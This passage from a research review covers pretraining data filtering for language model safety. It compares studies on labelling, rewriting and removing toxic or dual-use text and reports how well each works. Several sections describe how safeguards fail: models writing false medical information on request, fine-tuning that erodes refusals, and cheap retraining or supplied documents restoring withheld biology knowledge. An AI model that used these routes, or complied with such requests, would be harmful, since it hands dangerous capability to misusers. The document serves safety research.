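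Fact-checkers therefore accomplish the most when each decision covers many pages. They can rate sites, keep a list of checked claims for programs to match against new pages, and record when official advice changes. A dated list of withdrawn medical guidelines would catch the ministry's page, which site ratings would miss. Random checks of the corpus are less useful because a sample of a few thousand pages would almost certainly miss all 2,000 false articles among billions of pages.

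They can also fill data voids. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends more support for reliable journalism and research on neglected topics. A good article about Volnoye would give search tools and future training corpora a better source. But if the newspaper that publishes it blocks AI crawlers, the article may not reach either.

### Machine-written pages

Language models have made false pages much easier to produce. Alber and colleagues generated 150,000 articles in a day. One person reading 250 articles a shift would need 600 shifts to read them all, without checking any. Safety training does not reliably prevent this use. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models often wrote false medical information on request, even when they had the knowledge to recognise that the request was wrong.

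This weakens each filtering method. A new site has no rating, and its owner can open another as soon as someone rates it. A model can express one false claim in a thousand ways, so deduplication keeps all the versions and a search for known phrases misses them. Checking claims against a knowledge graph is affected least, because it does not depend on who wrote the page or how.

Many machine-written errors are accidental. If a model learned the ministry's 2014 advice, it may repeat that advice in an article dated 2026, and a filter can't use that date to recognise the advice as old. If other sites publish similar articles, the advice appears to have several independent sources. A later model could learn it from all of them.

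Developers can exclude sites with a lot of machine-written text, as Microsoft AI does, though this also removes accurate pages whose authors used a model to translate or tidy their writing. Using only crawls from before late 2022 would avoid most machine-written text, but those crawls would contain plenty of the ministry's old advice and very little of the advice that replaced it.

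## Does removing harmful text make a model safer?

A safer model might be one that is less likely to insult people or help with crimes, or one that lacks the knowledge to do something dangerous. Removing text has worked better for limiting a model's knowledge than for changing its behaviour. Filtering out abusive pages makes a model less abusive, but training on labelled or rewritten versions of such pages has worked better. Filtering out specialised scientific text can prevent a model from learning a subject, with little effect on its other abilities. If the developer publishes the model's weights, however, anyone with suitable text can train the model further and may add the missing knowledge.

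### Labelling abuse instead of deleting it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several ways of handling abusive text during pretraining. They used Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, to score every sentence in 1.95 million documents from the Pile. For one model, they dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to replace the lost text. For another, they kept every document and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence. This model learned what both kinds of sentence look like, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker to generate text.

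Text from a model trained in the ordinary way had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, on a scale from 0 to 1. Text from the model trained with markers scored 0.0011, about a thirteenth of that. The filtered model had the second-lowest score, but it did worse than the ordinary model on a reading comprehension test, while the model trained with markers did slightly better.

The researchers also trained models without markers on the first half or nine tenths of the text, then added markers to the rest. Neither model matched the one trained with markers from the start, which supports acting during pretraining instead of leaving everything to post-training.

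These models were very small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on only 3.3 billion tokens. The researchers also used Detoxify both to label the training text and to grade the results, as Longpre and colleagues did with Perspective, so they could not measure harm that Detoxify misses. No method made a model safe against a determined user. An automated search for prompts that provoke abuse was still finding worse ones after ten rounds.

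### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* tested a wider range of changes on models with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safest) to 5. Two smaller models then scored the rest of the text, and the researchers used the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible.

A language model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. For instance, a page about a souvenir postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

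The researchers gave each model the same safety post-training, after which all of them complied with almost no harmful requests. They then trained the models on math word problems, which is unrelated to safety but often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how many harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
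| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational articles | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm markers that steer what the model writes | 8.4% |

For the last row, the researchers also scattered a special marker through harmful text during pretraining. As the finished model generates text, a program compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Adding the marker only during post-training was much less effective, and about 30 per cent of requests succeeded.

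Training only on the safest pages, those that scored 0, made the model less safe. The researchers attribute this to the model never having learned what harmful requests look like. But this filter is extreme, and the comparison did not include the milder one that most developers would choose, which removes only pages that scored 4 or 5. Part of the improvement in the lower rows may also be because the added dialogues closely resemble the test.

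The *Deep Ignorance* team later attacked some of these models. A filtered version was not consistently harder to retrain than an unfiltered one, and prompts containing examples of the unwanted behaviour could still elicit it.

Several members of the *Safety Pretraining* team then studied when to introduce the rewritten text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens and began the interventions at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, or after 60 per cent. Until then, they trained each model only on safe text. They trained a fourth model on safe text throughout.

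With ordinary text generation, starting after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining produced the safest models by the end, and the fourth model was the least safe. With steering by harm markers, starting at the beginning worked better, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker means. An early start did not reduce general ability. The model with the earliest start averaged 37.2 per cent on standard tests, compared with 36.1 per cent for the model trained only on safe text.

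This is a second result against training on safe text alone, but it is not independent of the first, because the study reused the same rewritten datasets and model size. Starting earlier also meant using more rewritten text, so the experiment changed both timing and amount. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of rewritten text, which suggests that timing matters too.

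Developers may be able to improve a model's tendencies without removing any text. *Alignment Pretraining* describes adding synthetic text to the usual training data and says there is no obvious need to filter that data for this purpose.

### Text that only experts can judge

Most people can recognise an insult, but far fewer can tell whether a paper about how a virus infects cells contains something that would help a person build a weapon. The same paper might help someone design a vaccine, and its tone doesn't indicate whether it is dangerous. A labeller needs to know which steps are difficult in practice and which are already in standard textbooks.

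Researchers rely on a few shared resources, above all WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Specialists wrote the questions to test knowledge close to the dangerous kind while being harmless in themselves. The benchmark also comes with a collection of papers that experts have sorted. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, according to *Deep Ignorance*.

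Anthropic had no labelled documents when it began its own experiment, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some, according to *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The model's answers to ordinary science questions were the harmless examples, and a version without safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, was the best classifier of this synthetic text, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94, and the team used it on the pretraining corpus because Claude would have cost too much.

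They pretrained one model on the filtered text and another on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would get 25 per cent, the relative cut is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores for general knowledge, science, prose and code did not fall significantly. Results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret.

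Filtering had a modest effect. It removed a third of the measurable knowledge, and the unfiltered model had little to begin with. Chen and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds and highlighted the result for one of them, which may slightly overstate the filter's effect.

In their failed attempt, they combined the small classifier with the rule-following Claude model. The score on harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling, even though Claude had done best on the synthetic documents. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. A high F1 on synthetic documents is therefore a poor reason to trust a filter for dual-use text. The team also read samples of flagged text and found that it was the kind they wanted to remove, but this checks only precision, not recall.

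### A two-stage filter for biology

*Deep Ignorance* reports much larger effects from a filter that is simpler in some ways. A language model extracted about 6,000 specialist terms from the WMDP papers. A program then searched more than 400 million documents and kept the over 90 per cent that had fewer than two of these terms. A small classifier, trained partly on the expert-sorted papers, decided which of the rest to remove. The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model.

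The second stage, the classifier, proved optional for most of the text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In both of their main versions, the word list alone filtered the first 500 billion tokens, removing 8.4 per cent of the documents. They used the classifier only on the last 50 billion, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent.

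The word list discarded one document in twelve but did far less visible damage than the one behind C4, probably because its terms are technical and seldom appear twice in everyday writing. Filtering brought performance on the biology questions close to chance when the model had to answer without seeing the options. Scores on general tests barely changed, though the version that used the word list throughout lost a little general knowledge.

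More surprisingly, after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the published filtered models still had less knowledge of the withheld subject than the unfiltered model. The best post-training safeguards failed after less than a tenth as much training. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid those safeguards, but it added nothing to the filtered models' knowledge of that subject.

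Filtering did not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from summaries of the withheld papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one, so a model that can search the web may find what its developer removed. A post-training method that disrupts the model's internal activity when the subject comes up helped in this test, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

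### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text along with a few dangerous lines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Such a filter could in principle remove the two-line offer to sell pills and leave the rest of the opioid thread.

The researchers' models were too small to learn anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to train a model that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew related subjects such as biology. In one version of the experiment, the model could read the medical tokens but was never trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never saw it.

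To label individual tokens, the researchers used a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one topic. They selected about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the full corpus.

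They expressed the result as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their knowledge of biology fell slightly, and their knowledge of other subjects was unaffected.

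The figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend beyond the models tested. In this experiment, the computing needed for training rose roughly with the square of model size, so an unfiltered model that used a 7,000th of the computing would have about 20 million parameters, while the smallest model in the study had 61 million. The figure also doesn't measure how hard the knowledge is to put back. To measure that, Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading method of erasing knowledge after pretraining. Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much text after token removal as after erasure, but only 1.5 times as much after document removal.

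Filtering did not make the models harder to control, although the experiments on toxic text suggested it might. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one that had never seen medical tokens refused those questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. However, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

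### A precise filter that did not last

The study of protein models, led by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, is a useful test because its labels were unusually good. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from words. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so finding viral proteins requires far less judgment than deciding whether a web page is dangerous.

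In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8 per cent of the entries. They tested how well each model predicted hidden parts of a protein and the effects of mutations.

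The filter mainly affected predictions for viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. Without filtering, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. When the researchers removed only the viral proteins, it rose by just 0.071. For other proteins, the rises were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. But most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, so the averages hide large differences.

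Further training on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that retraining on the scale tested in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. So although filtering has a large advantage over other safeguards, those safeguards are extremely cheap to undo.

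The remaining obstacle is getting the data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, whereas an expert collection of hazardous documents might take a lot of money and skill to assemble. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biology models but doesn't block it. The case for filtering is stronger when the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders then can't freely retrain the model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could also offer the filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to people it has vetted.

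The protein study has limits that are common in expensive experiments. The researchers trained each model once and measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

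This may not have come from pretraining data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as a successor to Kimi K3 that uses the same base and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, most of the rise since K3 came from later training and persisted despite the removal. Breaking into software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it, so a developer who wants a model to program very well can't withhold hacking the way they might withhold virology.

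### Why some experiments favour unfiltered text

These findings seem to conflict with the case for leaving harmful text in, but most of the conflict comes from differences in what each group removed and measured. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering slightly weakened a model's ability to recognize toxicity. Li and colleagues found that training on 4chan posts made abuse easier to suppress, and Mohri and colleagues found that large models eventually do better when trained on an unfiltered crawl.

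Abuse consists largely of ordinary words, so a model that has never been trained on a hateful essay has still been trained on nearly all of the vocabulary, and can write something similar if a user pushes it. To refuse reliably, it has to distinguish hateful uses of those words from harmless ones, and examples of both help. Rathi and Radford think that refusing medical questions is easier because the model only has to detect that the material is unfamiliar. Their results support this, since their filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. This is some experimental evidence for the distinction between behaviour and knowledge that *Deep Ignorance* proposed as a hypothesis.

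The measures differ too. Mohri and colleagues counted it as a loss when a filtered model learned less, which is what a dual-use filter is meant to achieve. The same effect may even explain both results. Larger models learn more from the text they read, so they also fall further behind when it is missing, as both the medical and the protein experiments found.

Nobody knows how far that trend continues. The largest model in any of these controlled filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Filtering would then become less effective as models grow.

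### How much error each aim allows

A filter meant to change a model's behaviour can miss many harmful pages and still work, because one more hateful page among millions hardly alters how the model writes, and post-training can correct some of what remains. Wrongly removing harmless pages is the more serious mistake, because it disproportionately removes text in dialects and writing about minorities, and because a model trained without borderline text may handle it worse. Labelling or rewriting pages instead of removing them makes such mistakes less serious, since a harmless page with the wrong label stays in the corpus.

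For a filter meant to withhold knowledge, the priorities are reversed. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a twelfth of the models' training documents with little effect on general tests, and the team concludes in its summary of the paper that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. Removing too much still harms a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In Anthropic's experiment, an overly strict filter affected chemistry and biology first, and a model that knows little virology is less useful to vaccine developers.

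Harmful documents that a filter misses are harder to accept. Suppose that 0.01 per cent of Marin's 18.7 billion documents contained dangerous detail, and a filter caught 99 per cent of them. It would miss about 18,700 documents, roughly three-quarters of the number of papers in the WMDP biology collection (24,453). The missed documents would be spread thinly through trillions of tokens, which should weaken their effect, but a large model might still learn from them.

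Rathi and Radford measured this sensitivity by deliberately corrupting their labels. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold, but the filter then removed a lot of other text along with nearly all the medical text. With enough compute, a larger model learned most of the other subjects from the remaining text, though its general performance suffered somewhat.

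Rough labels were less of a problem when they were rough in a consistent way. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for single tokens. Experts could therefore label entire papers, which is much quicker than labeling words, and spend the time they save searching the text that the filter kept.
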